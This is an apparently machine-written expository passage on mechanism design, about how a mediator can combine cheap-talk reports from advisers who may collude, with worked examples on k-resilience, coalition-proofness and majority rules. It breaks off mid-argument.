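# How a mediator can combine reports from several strategic AI advisers who may collude

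## Cheap talk, mediators and group deviations

In game theory, information aggregation is the problem of combining reports from several informed parties into one decision when those parties care what is decided. For example, a car buyer might ask both the seller and the technician who tested the car, or a legislature might hear from two groups that have each worked out what a law would be worth. The advisers, who may be people, firms or AI systems, know something the decision-maker does not, and they may want her to act differently from how she would if she knew it too.

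The advisers' reports are usually *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff or commit the adviser to anything, and the decision-maker cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model, with a single adviser, in 1982. Adding a *mediator* can improve on direct communication. The mediator has no stake in the outcome, collects the reports in private, and turns them into a recommendation by a rule everyone knows beforehand. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives the example of a web platform that condenses expert reviews into advice to buy or not to buy.

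A mediator can compare reports with one another, which makes lying hard for an adviser who acts alone but may not expose advisers who agree on the same lie. Arieli and colleagues point out that one person can do this online by opening several accounts that all tell the same story, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The problem is therefore to find rules under which no group of advisers can gain by lying together, and to work out how much the decision-maker still learns under them.

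### The game

The setting has n advisers (called "senders" in much of the literature), one decision-maker (the "receiver") and a mediator. In Arieli and colleagues' model, the game proceeds as follows.

1. Chance draws a state ω from a finite list. Everyone knows the probabilities p(ω). Every adviser also sees the state itself, and the decision-maker does not.
2. Each adviser sends the mediator a private message.
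3. The mediator recommends action 0 ("reject") or action 1 ("accept"), possibly with some randomness.
4. The decision-maker acts. She is free to ignore the recommendation.

Adviser i then receives u_i(ω, a), where a is the action, and the decision-maker receives v(ω, a). The mediator has no payoff. Talk is cheap in the sense that these payoffs do not depend directly on what anyone said, so an adviser receives no penalty for lying itself and no reward for telling the truth.

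Let x(ω) be the probability that the mediator recommends action 0 in state ω. If the decision-maker follows the advice, the list of these probabilities, one per state, fully determines what the players get. This list is called the outcome.

### Honest reports and obedience

The *revelation principle*, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson, makes it unnecessary to search through every kind of message the mediator could invite, such as rankings, codes or long essays. If a scheme has an equilibrium, meaning a plan for each player from which nobody gains by departing alone, the mediator can get the same outcome from a scheme in which each adviser names the true state and the decision-maker does as the mediator recommends.

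To prove this, suppose that in the old scheme adviser i sends message m_i(ω) in state ω. In the new scheme each adviser names a state ω_i. The mediator works out the message m_i(ω_i) that this adviser would have sent before, applies the old rule to those messages, looks up how the decision-maker would have reacted to the result, and recommends that action. If everyone is honest and obedient, each state leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as before. If adviser i instead names a false state ω′, this has the same effect as sending m_i(ω′) in the old scheme, which would not have benefited the adviser in the old equilibrium. Similarly, if the decision-maker disobeys, the result is a pattern of actions that she could have chosen before and did not want. So honesty and obedience form an equilibrium of the new scheme.

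Arieli and colleagues call a mechanism *truthful* when honest reporting and obedience form an equilibrium in this way. Their argument extends directly to groups, because a joint lie in the new scheme has the same effect as a joint deviation the group could already make in the old one.

Obedience has a simple test. The decision-maker's expected payoff from following the advice is

V(x) = Σ p(ω) [x(ω) v(ω, 0) + (1 − x(ω)) v(ω, 1)],

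with the sum running over all states. Let U₀ and U₁ be her expected payoffs from always playing 0 and always playing 1, with no advice at all. She is willing to obey exactly when V(x) ≥ U₀ and V(x) ≥ U₁. To see why, subtract:

V(x) − U₁ = Σ p(ω) x(ω) [v(ω, 0) − v(ω, 1)].

The right-hand side is her gain from obeying when the mediator recommends 0. If it is not negative, she is right to follow that recommendation. Likewise, she is right to follow a recommendation of 1 if V(x) − U₀ is not negative. She therefore needs to know only whether following the advice is at least as good as acting without it.

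### Why one adviser may be useless

*Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) gives an example of how badly cheap talk can fail. A product is good or bad with equal probability. The customer wants to buy only if she is at least 3/4 sure it is good. The seller knows the quality and always wants a sale.

Any payoffs with that threshold will do. Let a good purchase be worth 1 to her, a bad one −3, and no purchase 0. At confidence q, buying is worth q − 3(1 − q), which is non-negative exactly when q ≥ 3/4. Acting blind, she earns U₀ = 0 by staying away and U₁ = −1 by buying. The obedience test comes down to

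1 − x(good) ≥ 3(1 − x(bad)).

In words, the advice to buy has to come at least three times as often for good products as for bad ones.

The seller makes that impossible, because whatever the true quality, he reports whichever state gives the lower chance of a "reject". Honesty can be an equilibrium only if x(good) = x(bad), and equal values pass the obedience test only if both are 1. So the mediator never recommends a purchase, and good products go unsold although both sides would gain from trading them. By the revelation principle, a richer set of messages would not help. Direct conversation would not help either, because a mediator can always imitate it.

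Much of this comes from the lack of commitment. In the rival model of *Bayesian persuasion*, the informed party commits in advance to a disclosure policy. Such a seller could promise to praise every good product and one bad product in three. A praised product would then be good with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, just high enough for the customer to buy, and he would sell two times out of three. The customer would gain nothing on average, since this policy leaves her exactly indifferent between buying and not buying. Under cheap talk she could not rely on the promise, because the seller would praise every bad product too.

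The seller's report is uninformative here because he wants the same action in every state and the mediator has no other report to check his against. Bias alone would not cause this. A seller who preferred not to sell bad products, perhaps to avoid returns, would report truthfully even if his margins on good ones were very high.

### Pacts between advisers

Adding advisers lets the mediator compare reports, but it also lets advisers deviate as a group. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player deviating alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates this limitation with a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise everyone gets 0. All choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

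The oldest remedy for group deviations is *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959. In such an equilibrium, no group of any size has a joint deviation that makes every member strictly better off. The definition does not require that members would keep to the agreed deviation. Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, interpret this to mean either that members are myopic and do not foresee a double-cross, or that they can sign a binding agreement. The definition also excludes side payments unless the modeller includes them in the payoffs. Strong Nash equilibria seldom exist in general games, and Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, report the long-standing criticism that the concept is too strong.

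*k-resilience* keeps Aumann's condition but limits it to groups of at most k players. For every such group K and every joint deviation, at least one member of K does no better than under the equilibrium. The assumptions about binding and side payments stay the same. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, justify the limit on the grounds that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. But a single number describes only crudely who talks to whom. Guo and Yannelis (2021) instead start from a list of the coalitions that can form, which can range from single players only to every possible group. If two of five advisers work for the same firm, such a list seems more natural than a choice of k.

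*Strong k-resilience* replaces the condition "at least one member does no better" with "every member does no better". A single winner is then enough to upset the equilibrium, even if the other members of the coalition lose. Abraham and colleagues give several reasons why the losers might go along. One player may have hijacked the others' machines, may threaten them, or may gain enough to pay them off. Strong k-resilience is therefore the natural notion when one person owns several false accounts, since that person decides what all of them do. It is a somewhat cautious way to account for side payments. They can make a pact worthwhile for every member only if the members' total payoff rises, but strong k-resilience excludes every pact with a winner, including those in which the winner could never compensate the losers.

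These terms are easy to confuse. Despite its name, a strong Nash equilibrium corresponds to plain k-resilience, because both rule out group deviations from which *every* member gains. Kapron and Samieefar use "t-resilient" for what is called strongly resilient here.

*Coalition-proofness* drops the assumption that pacts hold. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments, so any agreement must be self-enforcing. This condition is defined recursively. Any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group counts only if no smaller group inside it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all of its own members better off. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation from which all its members gain. Side payments are also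 ruled out, because nobody can enforce a promise to pay a partner afterwards.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this notion differs from Aumann's. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a version in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. Mutual defection is not a strong Nash equilibrium, since both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But either player would then defect for the extra point, so the agreement to cooperate would not hold, and mutual defection is coalition-proof.

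Moreno and Wooders also extend coalition-proofness to games with private information and a mediator. In their model, a coalition has its own mediator. The members tell it what they know, and it decides what each of them reports to the official mediator. However, a coalition-proof equilibrium does not always exist, and they give a three-player game that has none.

Collusion also complicates the use of the revelation principle, because an option that nobody uses in equilibrium can still protect the equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes three pirates with 300 coins. Each gets 100 unless exactly two defect, in which case those two get 150 each. If every pirate can also betray a fellow defector and take all 300, two pirates can no longer sustain a pact, because each would rather betray the other. A mediator who only lets advisers name a state may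 therefore remove the options that made conspirators distrust one another. Moreno and Wooders cite a related result by Ray (1996), that some coalition-proof equilibria cannot be achieved by devices that only tell each player which action to take.

With two actions and fully informed advisers, the worry mostly goes away. If all members of a group gain from a joint lie in some state, they must want the same action, since there are only two. The smallest such group can choose the joint lie that makes this action most likely. No subgroup can then gain by changing its part of the lie, so the pact is self-enforcing. For pacts that advisers make once they know the state, coalition-proofness therefore excludes the same rules as resilience against groups of every size.

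### Before or after the advisers know the state

The last argument depended on timing, which can determine whether players agree to deviate together. Bloch and Dutta give the simplest example. A mediator's plan gives two players payoffs of (0, 3) or (3, 0) with equal probability, so each expects 1.5. Before the draw, both would rather switch to an outcome worth 2 to each. Once they know the result, the player due to receive 3 refuses to switch.

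Both conventions are in use. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) defines *k*-resilient Bayesian Nash equilibrium by averaging payoffs over everything the coalition might learn, which fits a pact made in advance. It defines *k*-resilient communication equilibrium by applying the test separately to each thing the coalition might know, which fits a pact made afterwards. When pacts are binding, resisting pacts made in advance is the more demanding standard, because the members can include any later opportunity in their original plan. *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* (2010) contains a similar proof for protocols in which players receive their recommendations in several stages. When pacts must be self-enforcing, either standard can be the more demanding one, as Bloch and Dutta show.

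Whether a coalition can gain by deviating also depends on what its members can tell each other. Abraham and colleagues construct a game in which a player earns 1 for passing, 5 for correctly guessing another player's private type and −5 for a wrong guess, with two equally likely types. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the player passes. If the two can talk, the other player can reveal the type, which makes guessing more profitable than passing and breaks the equilibrium. Their definition of resilience therefore gives every coalition a private channel. In the advice game, all advisers see the same state and have no facts to exchange, but they would if they held different evidence.

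A small game illustrates most of these distinctions. The seller, a rival firm and an independent tester each report on the quality of the product discussed earlier. The mediator recommends whatever suits the quality that at least two of them name. The table shows how each adviser's payoff changes when a false majority reverses the recommendation that honest reports would produce.

| Adviser | Bad product sold | Good product not sold |
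|---|---|---|
| Seller | +3 | −1 |
| Rival | −1 | +3 |
| Tester | −1 | −1 |

The seller always wants a sale and earns most on bad stock. The rival never wants one and fears good products most.

Nobody can change the recommendation alone, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. If the advisers know the product is bad, the seller would like to lie but needs a partner, and either possible partner would lose 1. If the product is good, the rival is in the same position. No group can tell a lie that benefits all its members, so the rule is 2-resilient (and also 3-resilient) against pacts of this kind.

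It is not strongly 2-resilient, because with a bad product the seller gains 3 and the rival loses 1. If the seller pays the rival 2, each comes out 1 ahead.

The two advisers can also gain from colluding without any money, if they meet before they know the quality. Suppose they agree always to name the wrong state. Each then gains 3 half the time and loses 1 half the time, an average gain of 1, because each gets its way in the state where it cares most. The customer would buy every bad product and no good one, for an average payoff of −1.5 instead of the 0.5 she gets from honest reports. A binding agreement of this sort defeats the rule, but a non-binding one fails because the rival does better to tell the truth when the product turns out to be bad. Any other pact that benefits both must also include lies about both good and bad products, and one of the two will always want to back out. The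 rule is therefore safe against pacts that have to enforce themselves, even those made before the advisers know the quality.

Arieli and colleagues define k-resilience through expected payoffs, which suggests pacts made in advance. But the test in their proofs is whether, in a given state, all members of some group prefer the same action. The rule in the example passes that test, yet advisers can still gain by trading votes. The guarantee for plain k-resilience in the main theorems is therefore best read as covering pacts that advisers make once they know the state. Strong k-resilience does not have this gap, because if no member can gain from a joint lie in any state, none can gain on average.

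### Advisers who deviate for no gain

All the notions so far concern advisers who depart from the plan because they gain from it. Halpern lists other reasons for departing: irrationality, faulty computers, a poor understanding of the game, and preferences that the designer did not foresee. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, as one would expect from self-interested users, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these hosts may simply have enjoyed sharing.

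The corresponding safeguard is *immunity*. An equilibrium is t-immune if no player who follows it ends up worse off when up to t others deviate in any way. Resilience only rules out gains for the deviators. Halpern illustrates the difference with people at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No one gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But if one person leaves by mistake, everyone who stays drops from 2 to 0, so staying is not even 1-immune.

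The same can happen with advice. Suppose all three advisers share the customer's interests, and the mediator recommends a purchase only when all of them name "good". No group has a reason to lie, but one broken adviser that always names "bad" would block every purchase. Following the majority would withstand one such fault, but not two in the same direction. Withstanding faults is arguably the more important protection for the decision-maker, since a wrong recommendation harms her equally whether greed or a bug produced it.

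A *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium combines the two requirements. It is t-immune, and whatever some set of up to t players does, no group of up to k others can all gain by deviating, even if the t players help them and all of them pool their information. Under this definition a Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. Halpern notes that beyond this case robust equilibria need not exist in general, but that they can exist in games with a mediator. (Under suitable conditions the players can then replace the mediator with private messages among themselves.)

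The advice game always has a resilient rule because, as Arieli and colleagues observe, a constant action is always resilient. The mediator can ignore every report and recommend whichever action is better on the prior probabilities alone. Then no group can gain by lying and no faulty adviser can do harm, for any k and any t. The decision-maker is willing to obey, since she would have done the same unadvised, but she learns nothing. In the product example this rule is "never buy", worth 0 to her, while honest reports from advisers she could trust would be worth 0.5. The value of any other rule is the amount by which V(x) exceeds the better of U₀ and U₁. That amount depends on how much the mediator can vary x(ω) between states before some group can gain from a joint lie.

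## Checking advisers against one another when each acts alone

How far x(ω) can vary between states depends on how many advisers know the state and on whether they coordinate. If at least three know it and each acts alone, the mediator can vary x(ω) as much as the decision-maker's obedience allows. With only two advisers, the mediator can vary it less, because it cannot tell which one lied when their reports conflict.

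### Three or more advisers

For any outcome x that passes the obedience test, the mediator asks each adviser to name a state. If more than half name the same state, the mediator recommends action 0 with the probability that x assigns to that state. If no state has a majority, it recommends a fixed action, which can be any action.

*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli and colleagues) proves that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium under this rule. If the true state is ω and all advisers but one report it, those n − 1 reports are a majority when n ≥ 3. The mediator then acts on ω whatever the remaining adviser says, so that adviser cannot gain by lying. When everyone is honest the result is x, and the decision-maker obeys because x passes her obedience test. No rule can implement an outcome that fails this test, so the implementable outcomes are exactly those that pass it.

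This proof does not use the advisers' payoffs, so in the earlier example, three sellers who want a sale in every state would serve the customer just as well as three of her friends would. The mediator can recommend a purchase exactly when the product is good, which gives the customer a payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0 she gets from a single seller.

The argument extends to any coalition of k < n/2 advisers, because the n − k honest reports are still a majority. Such a coalition cannot change the recommendation, whether or not its pact is binding, whether its members form it before or after they learn the state, and even if they pay one another. The rule is therefore strongly k-resilient. Faulty advisers count towards the same limit, so k colluding and t faulty advisers cannot change the recommendation as long as k + t < n/2. With five advisers, for example, the rule withstands any two. Once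 a coalition contains half the advisers or more, the recommendation can depend on what its members want.

However, the incentive to be honest is weak. If the others tell the truth, an adviser's own report doesn't change the recommendation, so the adviser loses nothing by lying. The three sellers could also all report "good" every time. None of them could change the recommendation alone, so this is also an equilibrium among the advisers as long as the customer follows the recommendation.

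A small cost of lying helps with both problems. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies advisers who report directly to the decision-maker and whose cost of lying rises the further a report strays from the truth. For three or more advisers, Sanesi and Vaccari construct an equilibrium in which she believes any state reported by all but one of them. A lone liar bears the cost without changing the decision-maker's belief, so honesty is strictly better. The cost also undoes the three sellers' unanimous lie, since each could report truthfully, avoid the cost and still see the product sold. It does not undo a lie by two of the three sellers, because each liar's report is then decisive. Sanesi and Vaccari expressly exclude coordinated deviations from their result.

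The majority rule also requires all advisers to have the same information. Best, Quigley and colleagues (2025) study the opposite case in *Divide and Confer*, where each adviser holds a separate, independent piece of the evidence, so no report can confirm another. In that case, the decision-maker falls short of her full-information payoff even as the number of advisers grows without limit.

### Two advisers

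When two advisers disagree, there is no majority to follow. Let t(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends action 0 when adviser 1 names state a and adviser 2 names state b. If they agree on ω, the mediator uses t(ω, ω) = x(ω). If a and b differ and only one adviser lied, either the state is b and adviser 1 lied, or the state is a and adviser 2 lied. The mediator has to choose a single number t(a, b) that makes neither lie worthwhile.

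An adviser who wants one of the two actions, 0 or 1, has no reason to lie if the lie does not make that action more likely. This gives four cases, which Arieli and colleagues work through in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design*.

| Adviser 1 in state b wants | Adviser 2 in state a wants | Requirement on t(a, b) | A value that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at most x(a) and at most x(b) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | at least x(a) and at least x(b) | 1 |
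| 0 | 1 | between x(a) and x(b), with x(a) ≤ x(b) | the midpoint |
| 1 | 0 | between x(b) and x(a), with x(b) ≤ x(a) | the midpoint |

In the first two cases, all the possible liars want the same action, so the mediator recommends the other one without needing to know who lied. In the last two cases, the possible liars want opposite actions, so any response that punishes one rewards the other. The mediator can then deter both only if x already has the right order in the two states.

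Written out, the third case is a chain of inequalities. Suppose adviser 1 strictly prefers action 0 in ω and adviser 2 strictly prefers action 1 in ω′. Then

x(ω′) = t(ω′, ω′) ≤ t(ω′, ω) ≤ t(ω, ω) = x(ω).

The first inequality keeps adviser 2 from reporting ω when the state is ω′, and the second keeps adviser 1 from reporting ω′ when the state is ω. The fourth case is the same with the advisers swapped. So the condition is that x(ω′) ≤ x(ω) whenever one adviser strictly prefers 0 in ω and the other strictly prefers 1 in ω′.

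This condition is also sufficient. Each pair of conflicting reports has only its own two requirements to meet, so the mediator can fill in each table entry separately. The prior probabilities matter only for obedience, because the decision-maker must still be willing to follow the mediator.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, analyse the same difficulty when the decision-maker has no mediator and chooses a point in a policy space, such as a split of a budget. When the reports conflict, she needs a policy that gives neither adviser a reason to have lied. A fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when there is such a policy for every pair of states. If the advisers' biases point in the same direction, there is always such a policy, because she can choose whichever of the two reported states lies less far in that direction. If the biases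 are large and point in sufficiently different directions, there may be no such policy.

With two actions and no indifference, there are four types of state, and the condition takes the following form.

- In states where both advisers want 0, x is at least as high as in every state of another type.
- In states where both want 1, x is at most as high as in every state of another type.
- In all states where adviser 1 wants 1 and adviser 2 wants 0, x has the same value.
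- In all states where adviser 1 wants 0 and adviser 2 wants 1, x also has a single value, which can differ from the previous one.

When the advisers are opposed, x must be constant. Suppose adviser 1 wants 1 and adviser 2 wants 0 in both states ω and ω′. Because adviser 2 wants 0 in ω and adviser 1 wants 1 in ω′, x(ω′) ≤ x(ω). Swapping the two states gives the reverse inequality, so x(ω) = x(ω′).

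It follows that two advisers with the same bias can be more useful than two with opposite biases. Suppose two sellers report on the product and both always want a sale. Every state is then one in which both want 1, so nothing restricts x. The mediator recommends a purchase if both name "good" and advises against it otherwise. If the product is bad, neither seller can bring about a sale alone, and if it is good, neither wants to prevent one. The customer gets her full 0.5. Now replace one seller with the rival who never wants a sale. Both states are of the opposed type, x has to be the same in each, and the customer learns nothing. (When advisers speak in turn and the decision-maker chooses from a continuous range, Krishna and Morgan found the reverse: a second adviser helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never if they share a direction.)

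Arieli and colleagues also show that, to find the best outcome for the decision-maker, it is enough to compare four rules:

1. Recommend 0 only in states where both advisers and the decision-maker prefer it.
2. Recommend 1 only in states where all three prefer it.
3. Always recommend what adviser 1 wants.
4. Always recommend what adviser 2 wants.

The list is this short because the advisers' incentives only require one value of x to be no larger than another, and the decision-maker's payoff is linear in x, so at least one best outcome uses only the values 0 and 1. Obedience needs no separate check. As Best and colleagues observe, if her best rule failed the obedience test, a rule that ignored the reports would be better still and would also satisfy the advisers' incentive constraints.

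### A six-state example

Arieli and colleagues illustrate the two-adviser case with six equally likely states. The advisers have identical interests, and each receives 1 if the decision-maker takes the action they want and 0 otherwise.

| State | Her payoff from action 0 | Her payoff from action 1 | Advisers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
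| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

She agrees with the advisers only in states 1 and 2. Without advice she would always play 1, which earns her (2 + 1.9 + 2.1)/6 = 1 on average, while always playing 0 earns 2/3. If the mediator recommended what the advisers want, she would earn (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, so she would not obey.

To get her to obey, the advisers have to give up some of what they want. She needs a total payoff of 6 over the six states, and the advisers' ideal gives her 3, so they have to raise her total by 3. For each unit of payoff they give up, she gains 2.1 in state 4, 2 in state 6, 1.9 in state 3 and 1 in state 5.

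A single adviser who can commit to a disclosure policy starts with the concessions that lose him the least for each unit she gains. He gives way completely in state 4, which yields her 2.1, and provides the remaining 0.9 by giving way in state 6 with probability 0.45. The outcome, listing x from state 1 to state 6, is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.45). He loses 1.45 of his ideal total of 6, which leaves 4.55/6 = 91/120, or about 0.758.

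Two advisers without commitment cannot reproduce this. They want action 0 in state 4 and action 1 in state 6, so the probability of recommending action 0 must not be higher in state 6 than in state 4, but here x(6) is 0.45 and x(4) is 0. Suppose adviser 1 names state 6 and adviser 2 names state 4. The mediator would have to recommend action 0 with probability 0 to deter adviser 1 from lying in state 4, but with probability at least 0.45 to deter adviser 2 from lying in state 6.

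The advisers can take the missing 0.9 from state 3 instead. At a rate of 1.9, they must give way there with probability 9/19. The outcome becomes (0, 1, 10/19, 0, 0, 0), and each adviser gets (4 + 10/19)/6 = 43/57, or about 0.754. This is the most they can get, and it is about 0.004 less than the adviser with commitment gets. For problems with many states, Arieli and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the disputed states by the same exchange rates and finds the advisers' best outcome in a number of steps proportional to n log n, where n here is the number of states.

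A single adviser without commitment does much worse. Like the lone seller, he sends whichever report suits him best, so x must have one value, c, in states 2, 3 and 4, and one value, d, in states 1, 5 and 6, with c ≥ d. Best and colleagues derive the same two-valued form for any single informed adviser facing a binary decision. The decision-maker's total payoff is then

2(1 − d) + c + 1.9(1 − c) + 2.1(1 − c) + d + 2d = 6 − 3c + d.

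She obeys only if this is at least 6, so d ≥ 3c. Since c ≥ d, it follows that c ≥ 3c, so c = d = 0. The mediator therefore always recommends action 1, and the adviser gets what he wants in three of the six states, a payoff of 1/2.

The second adviser therefore raises the advisers' best payoff from 1/2 to 43/57. The decision-maker can also gain from the second adviser if she or someone acting for her chooses the rule. Of the four candidate rules, the first is best for her here. It recommends action 0 in state 2 and action 1 in every other state. Her payoff is then (2 + 1 + 1.9 + 2.1)/6 = 7/6, compared with 10/6 under full information. With two advisers, she thus gets a quarter of the possible gain over acting without information.

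With a third adviser who has the same interests, she would get all of it. The majority rule can implement any obedient outcome, including her own first choice. Under that outcome each adviser gets only 1/3, less than the 1/2 they would get if nobody consulted them, but no adviser can avoid this by lying alone. If the same rule is used to benefit the advisers instead, they get 91/120. A single adviser who could commit would get exactly the same, since commitment also allows any outcome that she is willing to obey.

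### When the two advisers agree on a lie

All the gains from the second adviser disappear if the two coordinate. The advisers' best outcome is (0, 1, 10/19, 0, 0, 0), where the entries are the probabilities of action 0 in states 1 through 6. In state 3, both advisers want action 0, and honest reports lead to it with probability 10/19. If both report state 2 instead, their reports match, so the mediator recommends action 0 with certainty. In state 4, the same lie raises the probability of action 0 from 0 to 1.

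No other rule avoids the problem. In states 2, 3 and 4 the advisers both want 0, and they can jointly name whichever state has the highest x. They gain nothing by doing so only if x is the same in all three states and at least as high there as anywhere else. Likewise, x must be the same in states 1, 5 and 6, where they would jointly name the state with the lowest x. A single adviser imposes the same restrictions, and the calculation above again leaves only c = d = 0. The decision-maker always plays 1, the advisers fall back to 1/2, and she does no better than with one adviser or none.

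The pact is also self-enforcing, as joint lies between fully informed advisers can be when there are only two actions. If one adviser breaks the pact in state 3 by naming the true state, the reports conflict, and the mediator recommends action 0 with a probability of at most 10/19 instead of 1. The penalty for disagreement that deters an adviser from lying alone therefore also deters either adviser from breaking the pact.

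Suppose both advisers name state 2 whenever the state is 2, 3 or 4, and tell the truth otherwise. This is an equilibrium between them as long as the decision-maker obeys. Each adviser gets its ideal payoff of 1, and she gets 1/2, half of what she would have earned without advice. The advisers don't need to communicate if each expects the other to report this way. The honest equilibrium gives them at most 43/57, so they have reason to prefer the dishonest one.

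| Advisers with these interests | Most each adviser can get | Most the decision-maker can get |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two, each acting alone | 43/57 | 7/6 |
| Two, acting together | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three, each acting alone | 91/120 | 5/3 |

The collapse is complete because the two sellers have identical interests. They were informative when each acted alone, but they become worthless once they both say "good" about everything. In general, when advisers can lie jointly, the mediator can no longer vary x among the states where both want the same action. A joint lie in a state where they want different actions cannot benefit both of them, so the requirements there don't change, and advisers who are partly opposed can remain useful.

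In Sanesi and Vaccari's cheap-talk benchmark, for example, a decision-maker gains θ from accepting a proposal. Adviser 1 wants her to accept whenever θ is above a negative cutoff, and adviser 2 only when θ is above a positive one. Each adviser recommends the action it wants. She follows them when they agree. When they disagree, she takes whichever action is better for her on average over the values of θ between the two cutoffs.

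Suppose θ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the cutoffs are −0.5 and 0.25. The mediator earns 0.1875 on average by following adviser 1 alone. With both advisers, she rejects in the disputed range and earns about 0.234, out of a possible 0.25. The advisers cannot gain from a joint lie, because they already get any action they both want. However, she would earn the same 0.234 by listening to adviser 2 alone, since adviser 1 approves whenever adviser 2 does. Her gain therefore comes from having access to the better adviser, not from comparing the reports.

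Comparing reports can help when neither adviser's wishes contain the other's in this way. For example, a legislature may want to reject a law only if it would harm both of two regions. Each region's expert knows all the law's effects but wants it rejected exactly when it would harm his own region. If the legislature followed either expert alone, it would reject some laws that it wants to pass. If the mediator recommends rejection only when both experts want it, the legislature always gets the decision it prefers. When the law would harm only one region, the other region's expert already gets the result he wants, so he has no reason to join in a lie unless the losing side pays him to.

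## Which recommendations survive when large groups can collude

Two advisers can collude only as a whole panel, but on a larger panel some advisers can collude without the rest. The majority rule protects the decision-maker completely as long as every coalition is smaller than half the panel, but a larger coalition can outvote the honest advisers. Advice can still help her in that case, because the members of a large coalition have to find a lie that benefits all of them. Theorem 1 of Arieli and colleagues gives the exact set of outcomes that a k-resilient rule can produce for every coalition size k.

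### Five reviewers and a grant

Suppose a foundation director must approve or reject a grant application. Five reviewers know which of four equally likely states holds. Rejecting is worth 0 to the director in every state.

| State | Her payoff from approving | Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 want | Reviewers 4 and 5 want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (G) | 2 | approval | approval |
| Disputed-good (DG) | 1 | approval | rejection |
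| Disputed-bad (DB) | −1 | approval | rejection |
| Bad (B) | −2 | rejection | rejection |

Reviewers 1 to 3 are lenient and would fund anything that is not clearly bad, while reviewers 4 and 5 are strict and would fund only what is clearly good. The director's standard lies between the two.

As before, x(ω) is the probability that the mediator recommends rejection in state ω. Approving in every state is worth 0 on average, so the director's payoff comes entirely from where she rejects:

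V(x) = [2x(B) + x(DB) − x(DG) − 2x(G)] / 4.

Without advice she gets 0 whatever she does. If she knew the state, she would reject only in DB and B and earn 0.75. The majority rule achieves this for k = 1 and k = 2, so the open cases are k = 3, 4 and 5.

### One set of reports, two possible coalitions

Suppose the three lenient reviewers name DG and the two strict ones name DB. If three reviewers can collude, either the state is DB and the lenient reviewers are lying to get the grant approved, or the state is DG and the strict reviewers are lying to get it rejected. The mediator sees the same reports in both cases, so it has to choose a single probability of rejection, t.

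- If the state is DB, honest reports would lead to rejection with probability x(DB). The lenient reviewers gain from their lie if t is lower than that, so resilience requires t ≥ x(DB).
- If the state is DG, honest reports would lead to rejection with probability x(DG). The strict reviewers gain from their lie if t is higher than that, so resilience requires t ≤ x(DG).

Putting the two together,

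x(DB) ≤ t ≤ x(DG).

The director wants the opposite, x(DB) = 1 and x(DG) = 0, which no value of t allows. If the mediator rejects after these reports, the strict reviewers can block a grant she wants to fund, and if the mediator approves, the lenient reviewers can push through one she wants to reject.

If the reports are swapped, so that the lenient reviewers name DB and the strict ones name DG, the same reasoning gives x(DG) ≤ x(DB). Each camp would be naming the state that seems to hurt its case, but the lie would help it under a rule that rejected more often in DG than in DB. So x(DG) = x(DB), and the mediator must treat the two disputed states the same.

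This problem doesn't arise when k = 2, because three lenient reviewers cannot coordinate. If three reviewers name DG and two name DB, the state must therefore be DG.

The argument requires that both the strict and the lenient reviewers be able to collude. If the strict reviewers worked for rival institutions and never spoke, the mediator could safely reject after the first set of reports, and the director would keep her 0.75 even if the three lenient reviewers colluded. A description of who can talk to whom, like the list of possible coalitions that Guo and Yannelis use, can therefore help her more than a bound on coalition size.

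Arieli and colleagues introduce the argument with four advisers, where coalitions of two are large enough for it to work. Advisers 2, 3 and 4 want action 1 in state 1, and advisers 1, 2 and 3 want action 0 in state 2. Suppose advisers 1 and 2 report state 1, while advisers 3 and 4 report state 2. Either pair could be lying, and each would have a motive. Let x(state) be the probability of action 0 in a given state. After these reports, the probability of action 0 must be at least x(state 1) to deter advisers 3 and 4 from lying in state 1, and at most x(state 2) to deter advisers 1 and 2 from lying in state 2. Therefore, x(state 1) ≤ x(state 2).

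### The test for any two states

In general, the inequality x(i) ≤ x(j) comes from a set of reports that could have arisen in two ways: in state i from a coalition that wants approval there, or in state j from a coalition that wants rejection there. In either case, the liars are all the advisers who did not name the true state. No adviser can name both i and j, so every adviser is a liar in at least one of the two cases, and each case allows at most k liars.

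Assume for the moment that no adviser is ever indifferent. Such a set of reports then exists exactly when four conditions hold.

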